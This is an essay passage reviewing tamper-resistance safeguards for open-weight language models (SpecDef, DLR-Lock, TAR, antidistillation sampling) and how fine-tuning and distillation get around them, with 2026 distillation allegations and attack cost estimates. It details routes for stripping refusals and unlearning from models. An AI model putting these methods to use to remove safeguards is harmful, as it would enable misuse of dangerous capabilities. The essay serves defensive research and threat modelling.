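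Roger suspects that more targeted damage to a network could bring near-perfect robustness for about 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Lee and Foote agree that this is promising, and Lee adds that the prospects depend on the capability being removed. Individual facts often sit in specific parts of a network, which a developer could damage without much harm to the rest. A broad skill such as deception draws on many other skills, including keeping track of what is true and what other people believe. If that is right, the essay's pessimism applies much more to broad skills than to narrow facts. Hazardous biology probably falls somewhere in between, because it combines many separate facts with general scientific competence.

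## Why do protections in the weights not follow a model's abilities into a student?

A protection that only slows fine-tuning should not reach a student, because it hardly changes the outputs that the student learns to imitate. Two networks can answer every prompt identically and still respond very differently to further training. SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' method for making fine-tuning ruin a model, is the clearest case because it barely affects the model's outputs. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a student distilled from a SpecDef model, so this conclusion is an inference, though one experiment at Apple comes close to testing it.

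### Different weights can give the same outputs

A network's function is the rule that links each input to an output, and many sets of weights can produce the same function. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a developer divides the weights before a ReLU by 1,000 and multiplies the weights after it by 1,000, the output stays the same. But a small change to the first set of weights now has 1,000 times its former effect, so an ordinary training step can overshoot badly.

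Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, construct two models with identical outputs on both forbidden and ordinary material. One step of fine-tuning on forbidden material still improves one more than the other, by a factor the researchers can choose.

Two such models would give a student the same gradients, because the distillation loss depends only on the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The student's weights also need not correspond to the teacher's. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that students often have far fewer parameters than their teachers. A student with half as many layers has no counterpart for many of the teacher's weights, or for a careful balance between them.

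### Why high curvature makes fine-tuning fail

SpecDef works by increasing the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves. Suppose a weight is a distance w from its best value, and the loss is ½Lw², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lw. A training step with learning rate η subtracts ηLw, which leaves

new distance = (1 − ηL) × w

With L = 1 and η = 0.1, each step removes 10% of the distance to the weight's best value. With L = 100, each step multiplies that distance by −9, so the weight overshoots and lands nine times as far away on the other side. Training converges only if η is below 2/L. In plain gradient descent all the weights share one learning rate, so the direction with the highest curvature limits progress in every other direction.

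Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result about the fastest method that uses only gradients. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that guarantees a result within ε of the minimum is

steps ≥ √(2L × D² / ε) − 1

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. This suggests making D or L larger, and Rosati and colleagues also consider trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum. They reject traps because bad minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. Increasing D does not work well either, since a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks. Curvature has no such limit, and multiplying L by a million multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about a thousand.

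### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a chosen number and inserts a layer that cancels the change. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues did this to the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers.

For example, a network with a single weight of 3 triples its input. SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 would replace the 3 with 3,000 and add a second weight of 0.001, so the network would still triple its input. Now suppose someone fine-tunes both versions to output 4 when given 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the original network's output rises from 3 to 3.1. The protected network's output jumps to about 900,000, because the gradient on the small weight is 3,000 times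 the error.

A learning rate of 0.0000001 would work well for these two weights, but a real model has billions of others. At that rate, a weight with a curvature of one would need about 7 million steps to halve its distance from its best value. Many language models learn nothing at rates below 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. An attacker who lowers the rate enough to keep a SpecDef model stable therefore makes no progress.

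SpecDef barely changed the model's outputs. Even with a multiplier of one billion, the MMLU score moved by 0.1 points, and the largest shifts on any benchmark were a one-point gain and a one-point loss. It did, however, disrupt fine-tuning. Without SpecDef, Llama-3.1-8B passed the threshold for harmful behaviour after 40 to 293 steps of training on unsafe answers, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of one million, every run ruined the model within about 10 steps. Three optimisers designed to adapt to curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

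A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable. On a model with 20 billion parameters, fine-tuning at one learning rate took 580 steps without SpecDef and about 16 with a multiplier of 1,000, though at least one of the runs also damaged the model. A multiplier of 10,000 ruined the model in every run. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can still undo the protection by adding layers, using resources proportional to the model's size.

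### What a student of a SpecDef model would inherit

If a SpecDef model has nearly the same outputs as the unprotected original, a student of either model trains towards nearly the same targets, so it should end up about as easy to fine-tune in both cases. Rosati and colleagues do not test this, but their mathematics supports it. They prove that, with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, and a fresh network does not receive the teacher's enlarged matrices.

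The student is also unlikely to develop weights like the teacher's by chance. If a fresh student of the tripling network starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, small training steps keep the difference between their squares constant, as in the earlier two-weight example. The student therefore learns to triple numbers with weights of about 1.73 and 1.74, rather than the teacher's 3,000 and 0.001. The same fine-tuning step that broke the teacher moves the student's output from 3 to 3.6.

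An experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues suggests that training rarely finds such unbalanced weights even when a developer wants it to. They took a small classifier of handwritten digits and rewarded it for moving far from its original weights, or for having a sharply curved loss, while keeping its outputs the same. They tried 29 strengths of reward at three learning rates. No run achieved both aims, although rescaling the weights around the ReLU achieves both. A student gets no such reward, so it should be even less likely to arrive at weights that resist fine-tuning. The experiment used only a two-layer network that had already been trained, so it is only suggestive evidence about large, fresh networks.

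All of this assumes that the student is a fresh network. A student made by pruning a protected model starts with many of the teacher's weights and could keep some of the enlarged ones. A student made by damaging a copy of the teacher, as in UNDO, could also keep some of them, because shrinking every weight by the same proportion leaves the large weights much larger than the small ones.

### The closest experiment so far

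Sakamoto and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they looked for ways around their own protection, DLR-Lock. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. DLR-Lock replaces each block with a chain of about 140 thin layers that computes almost the same thing with about as many weights. Someone running the model can discard each intermediate result after using it, but training has to store or recompute them all, so training through the long chain is slow and takes a lot of memory.

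They applied this to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, while its ability to predict web text stayed the same. When they fine-tuned both versions on Wikipedia text, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach its best loss, and at least 6.4 times as much compute. It never matched the original's best loss.

They then tried to recover an ordinary model from the locked one by training a student to imitate it. The student had ordinary feed-forward blocks and random starting weights. They observe that none of the locking mechanisms applies to this route, because the locked model only has to make predictions and the locked chains are never trained.

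Recovery still took a lot of computing. Of the runs that reached the best range of results, the smallest used 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run on the original model. Creating the lock took 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Neither figure includes the teacher's predictions. The student was still improving when the run ended. It learned more efficiently from the text collection used to create the lock than from other web text, and an outsider may not have that collection.

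The experiment supports the idea that a student can imitate a locked model without being hindered by the lock, but it only partly tests the full argument. The student copied every weight outside the feed-forward blocks, so it was not a fresh network. In the runs that used the least compute, it also learned from the locked model's internal activations, not just its outputs. Most importantly, Sakamoto and colleagues measured how well the recovered model predicted text but did not fine-tune it, so they did not show that it had lost the locked model's resistance to fine-tuning.

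Another of their results makes that omission more important. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they varied the length of the replacement chain from 142 layers down to one. Every version ended fine-tuning at about the same loss, which was higher than the original's. They conclude that this part of the resistance comes from a mismatch with the original design, not from depth. But every version had gone through the same kind of distillation, which could explain some of the effect. If so, a student might be somewhat hard to fine-tune for reasons unrelated to its teacher's protection. Fine-tuning the recovered model would help separate the two explanations, because its blocks have the original design.

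### What passes to a student from each kind of safeguard

The same reasoning applies to other ways of resisting fine-tuning. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrain only a chosen share of a model's weights, such as 70%, and leave the rest at their random starting values. They keep secret which weights they trained. Anyone who fine-tunes the whole model changes the untrained weights too, which makes training less effective. On one language test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained this way reached 63.8% after full fine-tuning, compared with 79.4% for a model pretrained normally. A fresh student would train all its weights, so it would have none that had to stay at their starting values.

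Other methods change both a model's outputs and how its weights respond to training. TAR, for example, adds resistance to fine-tuning on top of unlearning or refusal training. A student could learn the unlearning or the refusals from the model's outputs, but those outputs don't show how the weights would respond to an attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues designed a method to stop a model from acquiring a capability it may never have had. The method pushes the inputs of selected activation functions so far below zero that training signals barely pass through those functions. It also trains the model not to give forbidden answers. A student could learn to withhold those answers, but its own activation functions would let training signals through as usual.

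The table applies the argument to a fresh student. "Should" marks an expectation that nobody has tested directly.

| What the teacher has | What the student inherits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Most of it, given enough training | Strong: commercial distillation depends on it, and Lee and colleagues' students kept the wanted behaviour |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | It should inherit none | Inference from SpecDef, with partial support from Sakamoto and colleagues, who did not fine-tune the recovered model |
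| Refusals | Only what appears in the outputs used for training | Limited: *DUET* passed refusals to a student, but not to a fresh network |
| Suppressed knowledge | Little, if the teacher's outputs no longer reflect it | Direct tests on Korean and arithmetic in small models, but some leakage with children's stories |
| No knowledge of a subject | The same lack of knowledge, if the training text does not supply it | Direct tests with oracle teachers in small models |

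Refusals are the least predictable case because they depend on the prompt. A model that refuses dangerous requests may answer everything else normally, so if a student is trained mostly on other text, its training data contains few refusals. Casper and colleagues list distillation, pruning and model merging among the changes known to weaken a model's safety.

Distillation therefore undermines the claim that a model can't be retrained, but not the claim that it lacks certain knowledge. If a SpecDef model still shows a dangerous capability in its outputs, a student can learn that capability without inheriting the resistance to retraining. If the model has thoroughly unlearned the capability, the student still doesn't inherit the resistance, but it also lacks most of the hidden knowledge that a relearning attack would recover.

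In the second case, distillation could leave an attacker worse off. At the two highest learning rates in Rosati and colleagues' retest, the model trained on filtered data took longer to relearn biology than the TAR model. If distilling the TAR model produced a student as ignorant as the filtered model, the student would take longer to retrain than its protected teacher. The two models in the retest had different origins, so the comparison shows only that this outcome is possible.

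### Why threat models leave distillation out

A threat model describes the attackers a safeguard is meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the budget to train a model from scratch or distil one, and later name distillation as a weakness that their work does not address. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same exclusion, explaining that distillation needs only the protected model's outputs, so no lock can stop an attacker who has the budget for it. Li, Wang and colleagues define an attack as further training of the released weights. Tamirisa and colleagues allow an attacker on TAR a budget too small to distil a large model into a fresh network.

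These limits make sense for measuring how well a method resists fine-tuning. They also suit SpecDef's more modest aim of stopping people from removing safeguards by accident, which Rosati and colleagues distinguish from security against a determined attacker. Distillation falls outside that aim because distilling a large model is deliberate.

Excluding distillation is harder to justify than excluding pretraining, though. An attacker who can afford pretraining doesn't need the protected model, but one who can afford only distillation may still need it as a teacher. Pretraining a good model takes carefully chosen data and engineering skill as well as computing power, and a student can acquire some of the results of that work from the teacher's outputs.

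Sakamoto and colleagues treat distillation and pretraining as needing similar amounts of computing, but the comparison depends on how long the original model trained. They estimate that their recovery run took a fifth as much computing as a compute-optimal pretraining run, which would train a model of this size on only about 12 billion tokens. If Qwen3-0.6B trained on the 36 trillion tokens reported for its family, its actual pretraining took about 17,000 times as much computing as the recovery run. A fresh network would need far more training than a student that copied most of its other parts, so the gap between distilling into a fresh network and pretraining is smaller than that. But the exclusion may cover attackers who have far too little computing power to repeat the original pretraining.

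Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not yet studied distillation as an attack on tamper-resistant training. Most research on tampering concerns fine-tuning. The Apple experiment is a start, but it covers only one small model and its developers' own lock. In a direct test, researchers would distil models protected by SpecDef or TAR, along with the unprotected originals, into fresh networks and then fine-tune all the students. Without students of the unprotected originals for comparison, they could mistake ordinary side effects of distillation for inherited resistance.

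### Making the outputs harder to learn from

A developer who wants to block this route has to change the model's outputs, since a fresh student receives nothing else. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that an attacker can distil even an unmodifiable model into one they can modify. The method trains the model to scramble the ranking of its logits while preserving task performance. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, such a model might still give Canberra the highest probability but rank an unrelated word above Sydney.

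Students trained on a teacher's scrambled probabilities did worse than models trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that takes a little probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the others. Label smoothing gives no information about which wrong answers are plausible, so by this measure the scrambled probabilities did more harm than good. But the teacher still has to write good text for its ordinary users, and a student could train on that text alone. The student would learn less from each token, as it would from any teacher that provides only text.

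*Undistillable* (2021) proposed the "nasty teacher", a model that performs well but misleads its students, as a way to stop others from cloning a model. Developers of closed models can also alter answers before users see them or limit how much information each answer reveals. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences of these kinds with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, and none gave comprehensive protection. Publishing the weights makes the problem harder, because users can then read the model's full output probabilities and choose how to generate text. Only defences trained into the model itself, such as scrambled logits, would remain.

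## What has been observed when guarded models serve as teachers?

Most of the evidence on guarded teachers comes from closed models, which customers reach through a company's interface, rather than models with public weights. AI companies and the US government say that Chinese developers copied closed models on a very large scale in 2026, and researchers have measured how much students learn from closed models' answers. This evidence shows that a student can gain abilities from a teacher's text alone. It doesn't show whether the student fails to inherit a teacher's resistance to fine-tuning, because closed models are guarded mainly by refusals and filters. A company that keeps its weights private has little need to make them hard to fine-tune.

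The students in the experiments below also differ from fresh networks. They were already pretrained when they began training on a teacher's answers, so they had their own knowledge to draw on.

If a student can learn something from a closed model's answers, it could learn the same thing from identical answers by an open-weight model. The practical obstacles to distilling a closed model don't apply to open weights, because they depend on the company running the model itself.

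### What AI companies reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

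The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The daily averages in the table are based on reading "May to July" as all three months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
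| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. It said all the copying involved publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Reuters also reported, in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending Claude their own customers' conversations, some of which contained sensitive information.

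Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The counts also measure traffic, not how much a model learned from it. For example, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, but said most of them were used to clean up data Zhipu had already collected.

Even the largest total is small next to a pretraining run. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would amount to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. Long programming tasks could make the average several times higher, but the total would still be far too small to replace pretraining. This fits Anthropic's description, in which Alibaba used the exchanges to fine-tune Qwen models it was already developing.

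### How the accused firms and governments responded

MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had not publicly responded to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation in early 2025 over its reasoning model R1. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this accusation drew a rebuttal before the subject came up again in 2026.

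Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

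The dates in the advisory can't be right as given. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used the two for later versions of its own models.

The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make copying less useful. Researchers have only begun to test some of these defences.

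Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the accused firms on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhou describes a looser mix of technical defences by companies, limits on government purchases and support for American open-weight models. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and calling for Entity List sanctions.

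### How much ability passes to the student

Anthropic says its own research found large gains in programming, reasoning and using software tools from fewer exchanges than the accused firms collected. It also says a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. The company gives no figures for these findings.

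In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on answers that a guarded model was permitted to give. They found that this closed about 40% of the gap in a harmful capability between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

A pretrained student may improve without learning many new facts, because the teacher's answers can also show it how to use what it already knows. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, cite earlier work by Lippmann and Yang in which a student improved more when trained on answers written in one consistent style than when trained on a stronger model's complex reasoning. A fresh network has no earlier knowledge to draw on, so it would have to learn the subject from the teacher's outputs. Gains in pretrained students are therefore a poor guide to how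 much a fresh student would gain from the same number of answers.

Imitation also has limits as a way to build ability. Javaheri and colleagues trained a range of models on the same mathematics questions, either by imitation of a stronger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. Imitation gave lower accuracy in almost every case. The experiment covered only mathematics and fairly small models, but it gives reason to doubt that the number of copied exchanges measures how much of a rival's progress came from copying.

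An account from Anthropic suggests that a guard can limit what students learn when it blocks the relevant answers. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If this account is right, Fable's safeguards protected its hacking abilities from being copied, but other teachers remained available.

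As a teacher, a guarded closed model is much like an unlearned open-weight model, because in both cases the student is trained on few good answers about the forbidden subject. The main difference is that the closed model still has the capability, and its answers on neighbouring subjects may reflect that. A well-unlearned teacher should reveal less, though the TinyStories experiment suggests that harmless text can still teach a student a good deal.

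### Do refusals and other safety behaviour survive?

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In its September report, it stated that the safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has not backed either claim with published measurements of refusals in the models it says were illicitly distilled.

Whether a student can inherit a safeguard should depend on the kind of safeguard. Request classifiers and customer identity checks sit outside the model, so no student can inherit them. Refusals are among the teacher's outputs, so a student can learn them, as the student in *DUET* did.

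A developer who wants only another company's programming skill will collect few refusals, though, and can throw out the ones it does get.

The student's developer can also choose which of a teacher's behaviours to copy. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write alternative answers, acceptable to censors, to politically sensitive questions on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, a distilled model might often refuse or deflect questions while following rules quite unlike its teacher's.

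A refusal score for a distilled model is hard to interpret without knowing how the student behaved before distillation. Many students start from models that already refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when no teacher is involved. Whether a student refuses or complies may therefore not reflect what it learned from the teacher. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers would have to test the student before and after distillation and compare it with a copy trained on a similar amount of text from another source.

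### Answers designed to teach badly

Some defences try to make a teacher's answers useful to read but bad to learn from. Antidistillation sampling, from the 2025 paper of that name, does this by changing how the model picks each word. The company keeps a small model, called a proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student. For every possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would raise the proxy's loss on a task such as mathematics. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely:

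new score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the proxy

The company chooses λ, the strength of the defence. At zero, the model samples as usual.

The earlier example about Australia's capital shows why this can make answers worse for users. The teacher gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the estimated harms are −1, 0 and 2, because "Canberra" would help a student and "Melbourne" would mislead it most. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.30, so both students and ordinary users see more wrong answers. The method does better in practice, because a long solution contains many words that matter more to a student than to the final answer.

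*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that antidistillation sampling lowered a student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40% when it lowered the teacher's by 20%. Javaheri and colleagues judge that even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial product. Ngo and Chattopadhyay add that the method needs extra memory and computing for the proxy, and that the altered text sometimes contains nonsensical words.

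Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose a cheaper defence that changes the style of the answers. It follows from the finding that students gain a lot from copying a consistent style. They first have the teacher answer the same questions normally and in an unhelpful style, and take the average difference between its internal activations in the two cases. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction v. While the model writes an answer, the defence changes each activation a at a chosen layer:

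new activation = a + α × ‖a‖ × v

With α at 0.1, for example, the activation moves by a tenth of its own length towards the unhelpful style. One style includes a digression into an irrelevant problem, another includes a wrong approach that is later corrected, and a third is full of jargon. The defence switches styles between requests so that a student has no consistent pattern to copy. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that it made students from several model families learn less, added very little computation, and largely kept the teacher's answers correct.

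The defence acts only on users whom a separate detector has flagged as distillers, so everyone else would receive normal answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that such a detector is available, and much of the harm to ordinary users depends on how well it works. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million customers are distillers, and the detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. Those honest customers would get rambling or needlessly technical answers with no explanation, since the defence works best if nobody knows it is on.

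Jiang's *DistillGuard* compares simpler changes. Each student trained on a teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, altered by one of nine defences. Three defences paraphrased the answers to different degrees, three replaced some of them with plausible wrong ones, and three shortened them. Jiang scored each student on mathematics, programming and conversation, and only one of the 27 results showed substantial protection. Removing the teacher's reasoning and leaving just the final answer cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%.

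The same change did not affect the student's programming score, perhaps because the code itself shows how to solve the problem. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly higher than with no defence. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the conversation score fell only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten, and the mathematics and programming scores hardly changed. Honest users would have received those wrong answers too.

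These results may make the defences look weaker than they are. Jiang's student was an instruction-tuned model from the same family as the teacher, and it could already program well. Its steady programming scores may reflect what it already knew more than what it learned from the altered answers. A fresh network would depend much more on those answers.

Companies have nevertheless adopted a version of the one defence that worked. OpenAI and Anthropic now show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Users lose some insight into how the model reached its answer, and companies can't withhold the steps in every case. As Javaheri and colleagues point out, a researcher who asks for a proof needs every step of it, and a student model needs the same steps to learn from.

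### How to judge a defence that alters answers

Whether one of these defences works depends on what the other side can do. Libon and colleagues propose that every test state this along three dimensions:

- The query budget is the total number of requests that someone can send to the teacher.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts they have.
- The interface profile describes what they can send, what the company does to the answer, and what comes back.

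The first two differ because a person with few good prompts can still send each one many times. Good prompts take effort to write, while extra requests cost only the price of the service, until the company notices them. The interface profile includes whether the service returns token probabilities, which many companies used to provide but have since restricted. It also includes whether users can write the opening words of the model's answer, which Anthropic stopped allowing with Claude Opus 4.6.

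Nearly all published tests assume an attacker who asks each prompt once, receives only text and trains on it unchanged. The test of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 prompts. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is almost 29,000 times as large, although it covers many tasks. Libon and colleagues repeated the antidistillation test and found that routine tidying of the collected text raised the student's accuracy well above the level first reported, without any extra requests. They conclude that how effective a defence looks depends on the assumed attacker. Javaheri and colleagues found that further training of the student can also weaken these defences.

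The defences still have some use, since making copying harder may persuade some rivals to go elsewhere, as Anthropic says happened with Zhipu. But the published results don't support relying on altered answers to keep a dangerous capability out of a student model.

### Why altered answers cannot protect public weights

All of these defences require a company to control the user's access to the model, and it loses that control when the weights are published. The user then runs the teacher and decides how it picks each word, so antidistillation sampling happens only if the user switches it on. No company is there to run a detector that selects who gets the unhelpful style, or to replace the model's reasoning with a summary. Ngo and Chattopadhyay explicitly assume that users cannot see the weights, logits or internal activations.

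Libon and colleagues' three dimensions show how much changes:

| Dimension | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | The company's prices, limits and monitoring | The user's own computing |
| Data budget | The prompts that the user can write or obtain | Any text, because the model gives probabilities at every position |
| Interface profile | Text, often with summarised reasoning | Full logits, activations and unedited reasoning |

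One run of the teacher can teach a student much more if it provides full logits instead of only text. Suppose the teacher gives Sydney a probability of 0.2. Estimating this from text alone with a typical error of 0.01 would take about 1,600 answers to the same question. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within roughly 10% would take about 100,000. The logits from a single run give both probabilities exactly, along with those of every other token in the vocabulary.

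Distillation from an open-weight model also leaves no trace with the company that made it, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. The American agencies list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, among the teachers that Moonshot used. The counts of suspicious accounts and exchanges that companies published in 2026 therefore don't measure how often people distil open models. The remaining obstacle is the cost of training, which is much higher for a fresh network than for a short fine-tuning run.

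A developer could still train the alteration into the weights before release, as with the scrambled logits described earlier. Another method, DOGe, fine-tunes the teacher so that its ordinary text is harder to learn from, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay say that this lowers the teacher's own performance. Every user of the released weights would get the altered model, because the developer couldn't limit it to suspected distillers. The alteration would also be a weight-level safeguard, so someone could try to remove it by fine-tuning the teacher before distilling it.

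## What should a claim of tamper resistance cover once distillation is counted?

A claim that an open-weight model resists tampering should state how much the attacker can spend, which routes the developer tested, and whether the model lacks a capability or is only hard to retrain. Those routes should include distillation, although ordinary fine-tuning is the greater weakness today. Fine-tuning undoes most published safeguards for a few hundred dollars of computing or less, whereas distilling a large model into a fresh network could cost over a million dollars. If developers learn to block fine-tuning, distillation will matter more because it would then limit how much protection they could claim.

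### Fine-tuning is still the cheapest attack

The retest by Rosati and colleagues covered nine protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.00001, all nine Llama models passed 60% on the biology questions within 23 to 70 steps on average, compared with 20 for unprotected Llama. The most durable of the nine took about 50 extra steps, or 300 more practice questions.

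The table gives the results at two lower rates. ELM and NPO are unlearning methods, and circuit breaking pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction.

| Safeguard | Steps to 60%, rate 0.000001 | Steps to 60%, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 33 |
| RMU | Not reached (56% after 510) | 40 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47% after 510) | 40 |
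| NPO | Not reached (51% after 510) | 66 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation | Not reached (46% after 510) | 73 |
| TAR | Not reached (31% after 510) | 126 |
| GradDiff | Not reached (44% after 510) | 223 |

A test at a single learning rate is weak evidence of what attackers could achieve, because they can try several rates and keep the best result. A developer who tested TAR only at the lowest rate would have seen almost no relearning after 510 steps, but at five times that rate the same model failed after 126 steps. GradDiff lasted 223 steps on average, though this varied widely between runs, and the average fell to 90 at the next higher rate tested.

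Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers break even the best methods within several hundred steps. Methods that resist attack for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

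### What each route costs an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that compute is much of a barrier to fine-tuning, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Their fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or about 34 GPU-hours.

The estimates below assume that computation on the other routes runs at the same speed as in that attack, that training takes six operations per parameter per token and distillation takes eight, and that a chip rents for $3 an hour. The smaller model matches the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, and the larger one has as much pretraining as the Qwen3 family.

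| Route | 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 550 billion tokens | 14 billion parameters, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | $100 | $200 |
| Distilling into a fresh network | $245,000 (550 billion tokens) | $1.8 million (2 trillion tokens) |
| Training from scratch | $184,000 | $24 million |

For the larger model, distillation costs about 7% as much as training from scratch, but nearly 9,000 times as much as fine-tuning. This assumes the 2 trillion tokens Google used to distil Gemma-2-2B, and an attacker might need more or less. Nobody has measured how little training would make a fresh student worth misusing. Even with a tenth as much text, distillation would still cost hundreds of times as much as fine-tuning.

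An attacker facing a model that resists fine-tuning would therefore first look for a cheaper way around the resistance. In a test on a small model, getting around SpecDef by adding layers took four to ten times as many parameters. If the same ratio held for the 14-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuning run would cost roughly $800 to $2,000.

Good training data may cost more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting material for a real attack could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise. An attacker needs such data to train a dangerous capability into a model that lacks it, but needs less to distil a model that still shows the capability, because the teacher model generates the answers.

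A budget for a single attacker can also be misleading. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to a model developer. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.ai. They point out that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Few groups could pay $1.8 million to distil a model, but if one did and published the student, anyone could then fine-tune it for about $200.

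### When distilling a guarded model gains little

Attackers can choose the cheapest route to a capable model that they can retrain:

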